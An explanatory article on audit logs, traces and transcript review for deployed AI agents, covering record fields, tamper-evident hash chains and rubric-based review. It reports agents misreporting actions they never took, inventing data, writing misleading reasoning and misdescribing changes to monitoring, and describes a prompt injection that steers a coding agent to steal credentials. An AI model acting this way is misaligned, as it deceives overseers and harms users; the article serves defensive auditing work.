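# Audit logs and activity reports for deployed AI agents: from session transcripts to risk scores and recommendations

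## What deployed agents do and what records they leave

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, such as by running code, querying a database, sending an email or paying out a refund. It leaves records of what people asked of it, what it did and what results it got. Engineers use these records to find bugs, and organisations use them to check whether an agent stayed within its instructions, estimate how much harm it could do, and reconstruct events after something has gone wrong. An audit log is a structured record of events that an organisation keeps as evidence of who did what, when and with what authority. An activity report summarises many pieces of agent work over a period. A risk score is a number or grade for the harm that an action, a piece of work or a whole agent has caused or may cause.

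Software development gives a sense of the scale. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers then approve it. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, cite that figure and point out that the usual controls on code assume a colleague who can explain the change later. When an agent finishes, nobody remains to ask. (Both work at JFrog, which sells software-delivery tools, so they have a commercial interest in better records. The point about memory stands without it.)

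### The agent loop

The model only produces text. A program called the harness sends the model instructions and carries out the actions specified in that text, within the permissions the user has granted. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on which folders the agent may write to, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a closing message or a tool call (a request to use one tool with particular arguments). After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries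 the model again. This cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a closing message.

In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model's first response contains a reasoning item and a call to the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command and adds an item with the file's contents and the same identifier as the call. Some steps later, the model reports that it has added a diagram.

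Running an agent produces a fairly full record even if nobody plans to audit it, because the model needs the earlier steps to choose the next one. But the record has gaps, such as the reasoning item in Codex, which consists of a readable summary and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt. Codex also compacts a conversation that grows too long for the model, replacing the history with a shorter substitute. Anyone who saved only the last prompt of a long session would lose its early steps, so the harness has to write events out as they occur.

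### Transcripts, traces, audit logs and activity reports

A session is one continuous piece of agent work, from the first instruction to the last action, including work that the agent hands to subagents (other agents it starts for part of the task). Some writers define it more narrowly. *Inference after coding agents* defines a session as a single execution of the agent's loop, from the initial prompt to the final answer. Kainan and Hershman give every run its own log, with an optional field that names the parent run. The broader definition suits auditing better because, under the narrower one, a risky step that an agent delegates is recorded in a different file from the instruction that led to it.

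The transcript is the ordered text of a session: instructions, model output, any recorded reasoning, tool calls and results. Many people use "trace" as a synonym, but engineers who run large services usually use it to mean a set of timed steps, each recorded with its own identifier and that of the step that caused it. They can use a trace to draw the work as a tree and see where the time went, and the transcript to see what the agent had read just before an action such as deleting a file.

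An audit log serves a different purpose from a transcript and often contains very little of the conversation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample entry for one agent calling another. It records the time, identifiers for the whole workflow and the calling step, the caller's verified identity, the skill it invoked, the scope of its authorisation, and whether the task completed, failed or was refused. Transcripts often lack these fields. *Auditable Agents* (2026) warns that a dashboard of prompts and tool names can still fail as an audit record if it omits approvals, caller identities, the categories of data involved or a guarantee that the record hasn't been altered. An audit log should also be searchable both by user and by file. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, from the US National Computer Security Center, says an auditor should be able to find,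 for example, every time John used the system and every time anyone opened the nuclear reactor file.

Transcripts, traces and audit logs record individual events, whereas an activity report summarizes many sessions with counts, categories and notable cases. An OpenAI developer guide describes one way to produce such a report, which is to collect many traced runs, check each one, condense each trace into a short document, look for patterns across the set, and pick one pattern for a person to inspect. Condensing discards detail that readers of the report can recover only by going back to the transcripts.

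### Who can see what

No single party sees everything, but the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, sees the most. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Visibility into AI Agents* that whoever runs an agent has access to its inputs and outputs by default, but may choose not to store them to protect users' privacy.

The model's developer may be a different company from the deployer. If the model runs on the developer's servers, each prompt passes through them, and Codex resends the conversation history with every request. But the developer may not keep this data. Bolin writes that for customers who have opted into what OpenAI calls zero data retention, the company stores a decryption key but none of the data. A developer can therefore process an entire session and have no record of it to give an investigator a week later. If the deployer runs a downloadable model on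 its own hardware, the developer receives no data from the session.

Users see their own request and the agent's final message, and perhaps some of the steps in between. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agent developers build interfaces through which users can inspect what an agent did on their behalf. It also recommends that deployers configure logging and protect the logs from tampering, and that whoever coordinates multiple agents be responsible for keeping the audit trail coherent.

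The owner of the system that the agent acts on, such as a bank, an airline's booking site or a code host, also keeps records. The owner sees the requests that arrive and the account they come from, but not the instructions behind them. These records are valuable because they do not depend on the deployer's, so comparing the two can reveal discrepancies, such as whether a payment went through.

An outside auditor sees only what the other parties hand over. Research on auditing sometimes gives auditors more access than they would have in practice. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested automated auditors on transcripts that included the model's reasoning. It acknowledges that an observer of a real deployment would not see that reasoning, so auditors in the field may well find less than those in the experiments did.

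### Why a correct result is not enough

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Checking the database is more reliable than trusting the message, but it doesn't show the steps the agent took.

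Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent must verify a customer's identity before paying anything, and must pass any refund above $100 to a person. A customer asks for an $80 refund on a broken lamp. The agent finds the order by its number, skips the identity check, pays the $80 and sends a confirmation. The customer was who she claimed to be, the lamp was broken and the amount was correct, so anyone who checked only the result would approve the session. But the agent would also have paid a stranger who had found the order number on a discarded parcel.

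In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this a "corrupt success" and try to measure how common it is. They ran three models (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) on τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated retail and airline customers under a written policy. A language model then checked each transcript for breaches: breaking the policy, misstating it, inventing data, claiming actions the agent had not taken, and ignoring the customer's wishes or questions. It found at least one breach in between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes. Excluding corrupt successes lowered the share of tasks that a model completed in all four of four attempts from a range of 18% to 58% to a range of 2% to 24%.

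These figures are uncertain because the judge was GPT-5, itself one of the models under test, and because the researchers found flaws in the benchmark, including contradictory scoring, when they examined 131 cases by hand. All three models are also now much less capable than the best current models. The study is decent evidence that the gap between an agent's result and its conduct can be wide, but weak evidence for the size of that gap in any particular deployment.

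Some breaches also matter more than others, which a raw count of violations doesn't show. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a paper similar to *Beyond Task Completion*, checks agents' traces against the rules in their instructions, using the successor benchmark τ²-bench. In 449 of the 723 counted breaches, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the protocol forbade. This happened in 128 of 140 Claude runs, but it is hard to see how it harms anyone. In 11 other breaches, the agent did arithmetic itself when the rules required a calculator tool, which could give a customer the wrong price.

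An agent that breaks the expected procedure can still serve the user. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution. The airline might judge the session differently, so whether it was acceptable depends on whose rules apply. A reviewer cannot determine that from the final state or the transcript alone.

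### From event to recommendation

There are several steps between an agent's action and a decision about it, and each answers a different question. The table shows these steps for the refund case, with invented numbers.

| Step | Question | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What happened? | The agent paid $80 without an identity check |
| Record | What evidence of it remains? | A transcript with a refund call and no identity call before it; the payment system's own entry |
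| Finding | Did anything of note happen, and where? | "Refund without identity check", with a pointer to the refund call |
| Activity report | How often, and in what kind of session? | 40 of June's 2,000 refund sessions lacked the check |
| Risk score | How much harm may follow? | Moderate: small sums, but easy for a fraudster to repeat |
| Recommendation | What should someone do now? | Make the payment tool refuse any refund that lacks a completed check |

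Findings come from a reader, which can be a fixed rule, a language model or a person. The stages can vary in order. A deployer may score a single action before it runs, or act on one alarming finding without waiting for the monthly report. But errors in one row of the table carry into the rows below it. If the harness never recorded identity checks, a rule that looks for missing ones will flag all 2,000 sessions, and everything built on those findings will be wrong.

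Computer security researchers worked out much of this long before language models. Bishop's *A Model of Security Monitoring* (1989) distinguishes logging, which makes a record, from auditing, which analyses it. In his example, a guard signs people in and out of a building. At the end of the day, a clerk crosses off everyone who has left (reduction), checks whether those still inside have permission to stay the night (analysis), and calls the security office if anyone does not (notification). Bishop also proved that a complete log must contain the system's starting state and either every later state or every action that changed the state. A transcript is mostly a list of actions, so an investigator who doesn't know what the shop's database contained at the start cannot work out from the transcript what it contained at the end.

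### Where the practice comes from

James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consultant's study for a customer with several large machines, found that existing audit trails had grown out of billing and accounting records and rarely suited the needs of security officers. The study took the job or session as the natural unit of computer use, and proposed learning a normal range for each user (hours of work, length of session, volume of data) so that departures would stand out. This works much better against an intruder with a stolen password, whose activity is added to the real user's, than against a legitimate user who misuses his access. According to the study, audit data are nonetheless virtually the only means of detecting actions that are "authorized but excessive". An agent with valid credentials is in much the same position as that legitimate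 user, because the system it acts on will usually record an authorised account taking authorised actions.

Dorothy Denning turned the idea into a general design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which she presented in 1986 and published as a journal article in 1987. Each audit record in her model names a subject, an action, an object, any error, the resources used and the time. The system compares these records with a statistical profile of the subject's past behaviour and reports anomalies. The textbook chapter *A Historical Perspective* says the paper is widely considered the seminal work on intrusion detection. However, such profiles depend on the subject having regular habits. The 1980 study had already noted that "outside normal hours" means nothing for a user who works at any hour of any day, as many agents do.

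Chan and colleagues extended the discussion to AI agents in 2024. They define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and they examine three ways to get it. The first is an agent identifier, which shows that a request or other output came from an agent, and perhaps which one. It can link to a card that lists the underlying model, the tools the agent may use and the people responsible. If a regulator hears that an agent is running financial scams, it could match the identifier on a transaction to the card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. The second is real-time monitoring, which flags or blocks problematic actions as they happen. It does not require stored records, which matters to business customers who have negotiated terms without logging. The third is activity logs, which keep selected inputs and outputs for later investigation.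 Deployers and tool providers can both keep them. Some logs would have to be kept after the agent stops running, because harm can surface long afterwards.

The paper does not recommend adopting these measures immediately. More detailed logs cost more, take more expertise to analyse and reveal more about users, and people who run agents on their own hardware can bypass the deployer. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) sees some reason for optimism because developers can design an agent to record its own activity automatically, which human employees do not do, but it judges that visibility remains limited in practice.

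*Auditable Agents* notes that Chan and colleagues proposed candidate mechanisms but did not build a working audit system. Later work has at least made the requirements more precise. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats persistent identifiers and a log of the full chain of execution as foundational, and calls for identifiers that distinguish individual running copies of an agent. If ten identical subagents share one name, the log will show that one of them deleted a file but not which one.

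## Recording what an agent did and protecting the record

Investigators can use a log to identify which of ten identical subagents deleted a file only if someone decided beforehand to record enough to tell the subagents apart. They can't recover a detail that no system recorded.

### The fields of an event record

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers on the security of tool-using agents and describes a typical attack. A developer asks a coding agent to summarise recent bug reports. One report contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to read the developer's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The log shows a file read and a web request, both routine for a coding agent, but no field links the file's contents to the request, and the theft goes unnoticed for days.

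An appendix to the paper gives a sample entry that could make this connection. It records a single tool call, in which an agent reads a project's configuration file. The researchers offer it as an illustration and have not validated it in production. The table compares the entry with the attributes for a call to an agent in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, as they stood in April 2026. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity.

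| Field | What an investigator learns from it | Sample audit entry | OpenTelemetry attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The order of events | Date and time to the millisecond | Start and end of the step |
| Session | Which piece of work the event belongs to | Session ID | Conversation ID, if the software has one |
| Parent session | Which agent delegated the work | None | ID of the step that caused this one |
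| User | On whose behalf the agent acted | User ID | None |
| Agent | Which agent acted, in which version | Software version | ID, name and version |
| Model | Which model chose the action | Model name and date | Model requested and model that answered |
| Authority | Which permission the call relied on | Limited permission token and its remaining lifetime | None |
| Tool and arguments | What the agent asked for | Tool, file path and a hash of the arguments | Optional message content |
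| Result | What came back | Status, size and a hash of the output | Error type; optional message content |
| Approval | Who or what allowed the call | Name and version of an automatic rule, and its decision | None |
| Data touched | What the agent read and where it went next | Trust labels and the next step to use the output | ID of the data source |

The user and the authority need separate fields because agents often have far more permission than a task requires. A coding agent running under a developer's account can open any file the developer can. In the sample entry, the agent instead uses a token, a temporary pass that covers one folder and has 2,847 seconds left. If something goes wrong, an investigator can search for every call that used the same token.

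The two model names in the OpenTelemetry column can also differ. A program may request a model by a general name, such as "gpt-4", and get its answer from a dated version, such as "gpt-4-0613". Anyone who wants to reproduce the agent's behaviour needs the dated name, because the provider can change which version the general name refers to.

The two schemas cover approval least well. The sample entry records that an automatic rule allowed the call and how many times the agent's plan has changed since the user approved it. That count is useful because the agent may carry out a different plan from the one the user approved. But neither schema has a field for the person who approved a particular call, so a deployer would have to add one for payments, deletions and anything else that needs human approval.

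The hashes in the table are short fingerprints of the content. Anyone with the content can recompute its hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the content. Chen and colleagues favour hashing arguments and outputs over logging the raw text, to keep private data out of the log, although their own sample includes the file path in plain text. If nobody keeps the content elsewhere, an investigator can use the hash only to confirm a guess about what the agent read. Hashing protects short values poorly, since anyone can hash every dollar amount from $1 to $1,000 and look for a match.

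Researchers have not yet established how many of these fields an audit needs. Chen and colleagues examined ten benchmarks and found none that measures how complete an audit record is. They also compared twelve defence systems, only four of which address auditability even partly.

### AgentTrace's three surfaces

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that sorts an agent's activity into three "surfaces". The operational surface covers calls to the agent's own functions, with their timing and outcome. The cognitive surface covers prompts and the model's answers, including any reasoning or plans in them. The contextual surface covers exchanges with outside systems, such as web services, databases and files. Every event has a unique identifier, its surface, the time, and two identifiers that place it within a trace. In a refund, the model's decision to pay would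 be a cognitive event, the call to the agent's refund function an operational one, and the request that reaches the payment service a contextual one. An investigator can check whether all three events contain the same amount.

The package replaces each of the agent's public functions with a wrapper, so the agent's developers don't have to change its code. The wrapper writes a "start" event with a summary of the arguments, runs the original function, and then writes a "complete" event with the duration and a summary of the result, or an "error" event if the function failed. A start event with no matching complete or error event shows an investigator that the call stopped before finishing. If the model's output includes a marked-off block of reasoning, the wrapper stores that block as a cognitive event and passes on the rest.

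Some of these choices suit debugging better than auditing. A summary of the arguments might omit the amount of a payment. A logging failure never stops the agent, so it could keep paying refunds without recording them. For high-stakes actions, a deployer can instead write the record first and block the action if the write fails. The paper claims minimal overhead but reports no tests of the package.

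Cognitive events need particular caution because they contain only what the model wrote about its reasons. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, use the same three surfaces in simulated multi-agent systems and note that a compromised agent may deliberately record misleading reasoning.

Their work also shows that an accurate record can be useless. They tested a filter on traces from OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark of workplace tasks. The traces identify each browser click by the number of the page element and omit the text on the button or link. The filter did not flag two clicks that a more thorough check had flagged in unsafe runs, because the number didn't show what the agent had clicked.

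### The OpenTelemetry conventions

If every agent used the same field names, one tool could read all their logs. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are the main attempt to standardize these names. They use spans, which are records of single timed steps, for running a tool, calling an agent, and calling a model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes a model-call span as covering one request, to which the model responds with an answer or a tool call.

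The conventions still have the status "Development", so field names can change, and they often have. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to version 1.41, the newest it covers as of May 2026. Version 1.37 replaced the field for the model's provider. Version 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. Version 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens and distinguished calls to an agent in the same program from calls to a remote one. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions into their own repository, which had no official release by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). The old web page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now only directs readers to the new repository.

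An auditor may therefore find the same thing recorded under several names in one archive. A search for the new provider field will miss every event recorded under the old name. The problem won't disappear soon, because OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing logging software not to change which version of the field names it emits by default. Two agents in the same company can therefore write different field names on the same day.

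Prompts, model outputs and system instructions are not recorded by default, because they are likely to contain personal data. Even when a deployer turns them on, logging software may truncate them. Without them, the record of a refund would show which agent and model handled it and how long it took, but might well lack the amount.

OpenTelemetry also lists the attributes that software should set early so that they can inform "sampling decisions" about which traces to keep. Many companies keep only a fraction of their traces, which is enough to measure average speed but not enough for an audit log, because most refunds would be missing.

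### Where to capture events

A deployer can record the same refund in at least five places, including a tool gateway, a service that passes agents' requests on to tools. Chen and colleagues suggest that platforms could, in principle, standardise such recording at the layer MCP provides.

| Capture point | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts and responses, including the tool calls that the model requested | Whether the harness ran those calls, and with what effect |
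| Agent software | Instructions, responses, tool calls, results and approvals, in order | What a program did after the agent started it |
| Tool gateway | Requests from every agent to every connected tool, including refusals | The agent's instructions; anything done by another route, such as a shell command |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | The purpose of an action; changes inside remote systems |
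| Target application | The change itself, such as a payment, and the account that made it | The user's request and the agent's instructions |

Suppose an agent writes a clean-up script and runs it, deleting 3,000 files. The agent software records one command, `python cleanup.py`, and a message that it finished. The operating system can record all the deletions, but not the request that led to them. An audit therefore needs both records to establish which files were deleted and why.

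Some tools try to connect an agent's prompts with events in the operating system. AlSayyad and colleagues describe one, AgentSight, which observes events in the system's core through eBPF, a facility for running small monitoring programs there, and matches them with the prompts. They think such methods still reveal little about the agent's internal reasoning, and they present AgentTrace as a complement.

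Products differ even at a single capture point. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) recorded coding agents as they checked whether security flaws in software libraries endangered the applications that used them. The researchers took tool calls from a central log database for agents running in Codex, but from a file that Claude Code writes for agents running there. A deployer with several brands of agent has to do the same kind of conversion work before comparing their logs.

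### Joining requests into sessions

Software such as Codex resends the conversation at each step, so the model provider receives a 50-step session as 50 separate requests, each containing most of the one before. Somebody has to join the requests before anyone can read the session as a whole.

Giving all records of a conversation a shared identifier is the simplest way to link them. OpenTelemetry provides a conversation ID, but asks logging software to fill it in only when it is readily available. It is available if the agent framework manages the history or the provider stores the conversation on its own servers. Developers whose own code keeps the history may add an ID, but the conventions don't require it.

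Without an identifier, an analyst can compare the texts of the requests. If request 12 begins with the whole of request 11, the two very probably belong to the same conversation. This method fails when the harness compacts a long conversation, because the next request then begins with a new summary. It can also group unrelated requests, for example when a program sends a thousand of them that all start with the same standing instructions.

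Subagents cause a different break because a subagent usually starts with a fresh prompt that contains only its part of the task, so its first request may share no text with the parent's. To preserve the link, the parent's software has to pass its identifier to the subagent's software, which has to record it. AgentTrace's wrapper reuses an identifier if it receives one and otherwise creates a new one. If the hand-off fails, it therefore produces two well-formed but unconnected traces and no error message.

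Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, tells its customers to give every subagent its own name and to have the calling agent record the hand-off. An agent without a name appears in Honeycomb's timeline as "Unknown".

An agent's stored memory can connect sessions that happen months apart. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the system stores a note that the user prefers one testing tool to another, along with the session and tool call that produced the note, the rule that authorised the write and an expiry date. If an attacker plants a false note in March and the agent acts on it in May, an investigator starting from the May session can trace the note to its origin. Matching sessions by time or user would probably not reveal the connection.

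### What full logging costs to store

Barsch and colleagues report that their agents processed a median of 1.7 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per case with Google's Gemma 4, and 7.6 million with Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. At roughly four bytes per token, 7.6 million tokens is about 30 megabytes of text.

Most of this is probably repetition. In the cases that the researchers reviewed by hand, Qwen 3.8 made about 125 tool calls per assessment. If each step adds the same amount of text and each request repeats everything before it, a session of *n* steps sends 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 portions of text, of which only *n* are different. For 125 steps, that is 7,875 portions, 63 times the number of different ones. Storing each event once would take about half a megabyte.

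For a deployer with 1,000 such sessions a day, the two methods produce about 11 terabytes and 180 gigabytes a year. These rough figures assume that the token totals include the repeated history. They leave out compression, which would shrink both, and screenshots, which would add a lot.

The log format is partly responsible for the repetition. OpenTelemetry's field for input messages holds the whole chat history that the model received, so a deployer who turns it on for every model call stores the early messages repeatedly. Recording each message as a separate event avoids this, but Greptime reports that in long conversations this produced many small entries that were hard to search and correlate. A deployer can instead store each message once and have every request refer to it by its hash, though reading a session then takes some extra work.

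Even with the wasteful method, storing a 30-megabyte session for a year costs less than one cent, assuming a price of two cents per gigabyte a month. Saving disk space is therefore seldom a good reason to discard the arguments of a tool call. Indexing the logs for search, reading them and protecting the personal data in them all cost more than storing them. The law also affects how long a deployer may or must keep the logs.

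### An example session

In the invented session below, a shop's support agent may refund up to $100 on its own, and a person must approve anything larger. The limit appears in the agent's instructions and in a policy-checking tool, but the payment tool does not enforce it.

| No. | Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:09 | Session starts | Instructions, version 12, with the $100 limit |
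| 2 | 10:02:11 | Customer's message | Asks for a $40 refund on a broken kettle, order 5512 |
| 3 | 10:02:15 | Order lookup | Order 5512, one kettle, $40 paid |
| 4 | 10:02:20 | Identity check | Passed |
| 5 | 10:02:26 | Policy check | Refund of $40: allowed, no human approval needed |
| 6 | 10:02:31 | Refund | $400 to the customer's card: succeeded |
| 7 | 10:02:36 | Email to the customer | "We have refunded $40 to your card" |
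| 8 | 10:02:40 | Agent's closing report | "Refunded $40 and notified the customer" |

With the fields from the start of this section, the record of event 6 might look like this:

```
sequence      6
time          2026-09-14T10:02:31.408Z
session       s-7731   (parent session: none)
user          customer c-2088
agent         refund-support 3.2, running copy 14
model         requested and answering model, with date
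authority     service account "support-pay", no cap on amount
tool          issue_refund
arguments     order 5512, amount 400.00 USD
result        succeeded, payment P-90417
approval      policy check in event 5, for 40.00 USD
data touched  order 5512, stored card of c-2088
```

The error is easy to find here because the log includes the arguments. If the deployer had kept only tool names and outcomes, the log would show a list of successful steps in the right order, including the identity check. If the deployer had kept only hashes of the arguments, an investigator could still establish that the amount wasn't $40 by hashing the call with that amount and comparing the hashes. The email and the closing report alone wouldn't reveal the error, because they agree with each other and with the customer's request.

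The approval field has a subtler problem. A check correctly approved a $40 refund, but that approval didn't cover the payment that followed. A log that recorded only "approved: yes" would make the payment look authorised. An approval should include the exact arguments, or a hash of them, so that software can check the call against them before it runs. Chen and colleagues' sample entry includes something similar, a hash of the context in which the rule was applied.

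None of the eight events shows why the agent paid ten times the right amount. It may have misplaced a decimal point or followed an instruction hidden in the order data. Recorded reasoning might help an investigator tell which, though the doubts raised above about such reasoning still apply.

### Detecting changes to the log

Suppose that someone wants to hide the mistake and changes 400 to 40 in the stored copy of event 6. A hash chain makes this change detectable. For each event, the logging system computes

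*h*ᵢ = *H*(eventᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

where *H* is a cryptographic hash function and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on the current event and, through the previous hash, on all earlier events. If event 6 changes, *h*₆ changes too, and so do *h*₇ and *h*₈. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find that the results no longer match the stored hashes.

But someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute all the hashes after event 6, and the new chain will be consistent. So the deployer has to send the latest hash regularly to a place that this person can't change, such as an outside auditor's system. If the deployer does so every hour, a forger can rewrite only the events since the last sent hash without being detected. Sending the hashes also helps the auditor detect when someone cuts off the end of the log. If someone deletes events 7 and 8, the first six still form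 a valid chain, but an auditor who holds *h*₈ will notice that it is missing from the log.

Checking a single entry in a hash chain is slow. To verify event 6 against a hash from a million events later, the auditor needs all the events in between. A Merkle tree avoids this. The logging system hashes each event, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root.

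In the example, let *L*₁ to *L*₈ be the hashes of the eight events. To prove that event 6 belongs to the log, the deployer gives the auditor the event and three hashes: *L*₅, the combined hash of events 7 and 8, and the combined hash of events 1 to 4. The auditor computes *L*₆ from the event and combines it with *L*₅. She then combines the result with the hash for events 7 and 8, and combines that result with the hash for events 1 to 4. If the final hash matches the root she received earlier, the event belongs to the log.

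The proof needs one hash per level of the tree, or about log₂ *n* hashes for *n* events. A proof for a million events needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A proof of similar length can show that yesterday's log forms the unchanged beginning of today's. The auditor doesn't have to see any other customer's events. But someone could guess the contents of short events from the neighbouring hashes in a proof, so the deployer should add a random value to each event before hashing it.

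These methods reveal changes but don't prevent them, and a damaged log may be beyond repair. Prevention depends on where the log is kept. AgentTrace opens its log files in append-only mode but stores them locally, so an agent that can run commands under the same account may be able to edit or delete them by other means. In a stricter design described by Zhang and colleagues, agents can send events to an isolated logging system but can't read or change what it has stored. They assume that this isolation holds, and their experiments did not include attempts to break it.

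Missing events need a separate safeguard, because a system computes hashes only for the events it receives. If the agent software numbers each event before sending it, a jump from 5 to 7 shows that event 6 is missing. Random identifiers, which AgentTrace uses, can't reveal such a gap. The agent software has to assign the numbers, because a storage system that numbered events on arrival would give event 7 the number 6. Losses at the end of a session leave no gap either, so each session also needs a closing event that records the total number of events. Numbering can't detect actions that the software never recorded.

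### Comparing the log with an independent record

A perfect hash chain over the example session would prove that the agent reported a refund of $40, but not that the report was true. Hashes, trees and append-only storage protect an entry from the moment it enters the log. They don't show whether the entry was accurate or whether other events are missing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious agent can try to leave a clean-looking trace even if it can't alter the trace later.

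The danger is not hypothetical. Investigators found falsified records in 2026. OpenAI has reported that an agent misdescribed its own changes to monitoring.

The remedy is to compare the agent's account with a record that the agent did not write. In the system Barsch and colleagues built on this principle, one agent investigates a possible security flaw and submits a verdict with supporting claims, which the system treats as untrusted. The system separately records the agent's tool calls, including file access and web requests. A second agent receives the claims and these records, but not the software under investigation, and checks whether the recorded actions support each claim.

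In a sample that the researchers examined by hand, the investigating agents claimed 11 times to have obtained outside material, such as a security advisory. The checking agents rated four of the claims as supported, four as partly supported, one as unsupported and two as contradicted. In the two contradicted cases, the records contained no retrieval of the advisory, so the agents had either invented its contents or recalled them from training. An auditor who saw only the agents' reports would have had no reason to doubt them.

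The sample is small, and the checkers make mistakes. The researchers reviewed 2,757 individual checks and judged 85% correct. The records don't depend on what the model writes in its report, but they come from the same software that runs the agent, so a fault in that software could affect every record at once. A missing retrieval is good evidence against a claim only if the software would have recorded the retrieval had it happened.

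In the refund example, the payment company's ledger is a better second record because neither the agent nor the shop can edit it. It lists payment P-90417 for $400. The shop can match this entry to event 6 by payment number. Matching by time is less safe because the two companies' clocks may differ and several refunds may fall in the same second. The shop can then compare the $400 with the amounts in the policy check, the email and the closing report.

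The shop should compare the log and the ledger in both directions. Checking logged refunds against the ledger can reveal refunds that the agent reported but never paid. Checking ledger payments against the log can reveal payments from the agent's account that were never logged, which no check of the log alone could find. The method works only for facts that the second system records. The ledger can confirm how much money left the account, but not whether the kettle was broken or whether the agent checked the customer's identity.

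## Reading transcripts: rules, language models and people

Somebody has to read the transcript to find out whether an agent misled a customer or ignored an instruction, because payment ledgers don't record this. People read transcripts slowly. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four specialists mark the errors in 148 agent traces, which took 30 to 40 minutes per trace. At that speed, one person can read about 13 traces in an eight-hour day.

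A deployer with thousands of sessions can review them in stages. Fixed rules check every session, a language model reads the parts that require judgement, and a person reads the doubtful and serious cases.

### From transcript to finding

Software first splits the transcript into numbered steps, each containing what the agent wrote, the tool call it made and the result. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing how much of the transcript to read at a time to suit the question. A single tool call is enough to detect a timeout, but detecting a contradiction between the agent's plan and its later actions requires the whole transcript.

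Fixed rules take little compute and return the same result for the same input, so they suit anything with an exact definition. In the example session, a rule that compares each refund with the approved amount would flag event 6 without a language model.

Rules are bad at detecting meaning. Dubois and colleagues suspected that agents had scored unexpectedly low on a set of cybersecurity puzzles because the agents were refusing parts of the work. They searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but a manual check showed that the models refused in many ways, some without any obvious keyword. The researchers then gave a language model whole transcripts and definitions of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal with real progress, avoidance without an open refusal, and persistent refusal.

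A written set of definitions like this is called a rubric. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares writing one to a funnel. The analyst starts with a broad question, such as whether the agent cheated, reads some transcripts to see what makes the answer unclear, and narrows the question to a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. How strict the rubric should be depends on its use. If a deployer is looking for deleted databases, the rubric should flag too much rather than too little, because such events are rare and a person can quickly dismiss the false alarms. If the deployer wants to know how common a behaviour is, both false alarms and misses distort the estimate.

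Here is an invented rubric for the shop's refund agent:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the agent tell the customer anything about its own actions that the log contradicts? |
| Material to read | The agent's instructions, its messages to the customer, and all tool calls with their results |
| None | Every statement about an action matches a recorded result |
| Minor | A statement is wrong, but the error can't cost the customer or the shop anything |
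| Material | A statement is wrong about money, or about whether the agent did what the customer asked |
| Cannot tell | The event that would settle the question is missing or cut off |
| Other | Something else looks wrong; describe it |
| Counts | "Your refund is complete", when the refund call failed |
| Does not count | "The money should arrive within five days", which is a forecast |
| Answer | First explain, then cite event numbers and exact words, then choose a label |

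Dubois and colleagues recommend several of these features, including examples of what does and doesn't count, an "other" category for unanticipated problems, and an explanation before the label. They also recommend citations, because a language model's output sometimes describes something that clearly isn't in the transcript. Software can check that a cited event exists and contains the quoted words before a person reviews the finding.

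For the example session, the reader might return this finding:

```
finding       f-0193
session       s-7731
explanation   The email gives the refund as $40. The payment
              tool sent $400, and the call succeeded.
evidence      event 6: "amount 400.00 USD"
              event 7: "We have refunded $40 to your card"
label         material
confidence    high
reader        rubric version 4, model name and date
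next step     a person, because money left the account
```

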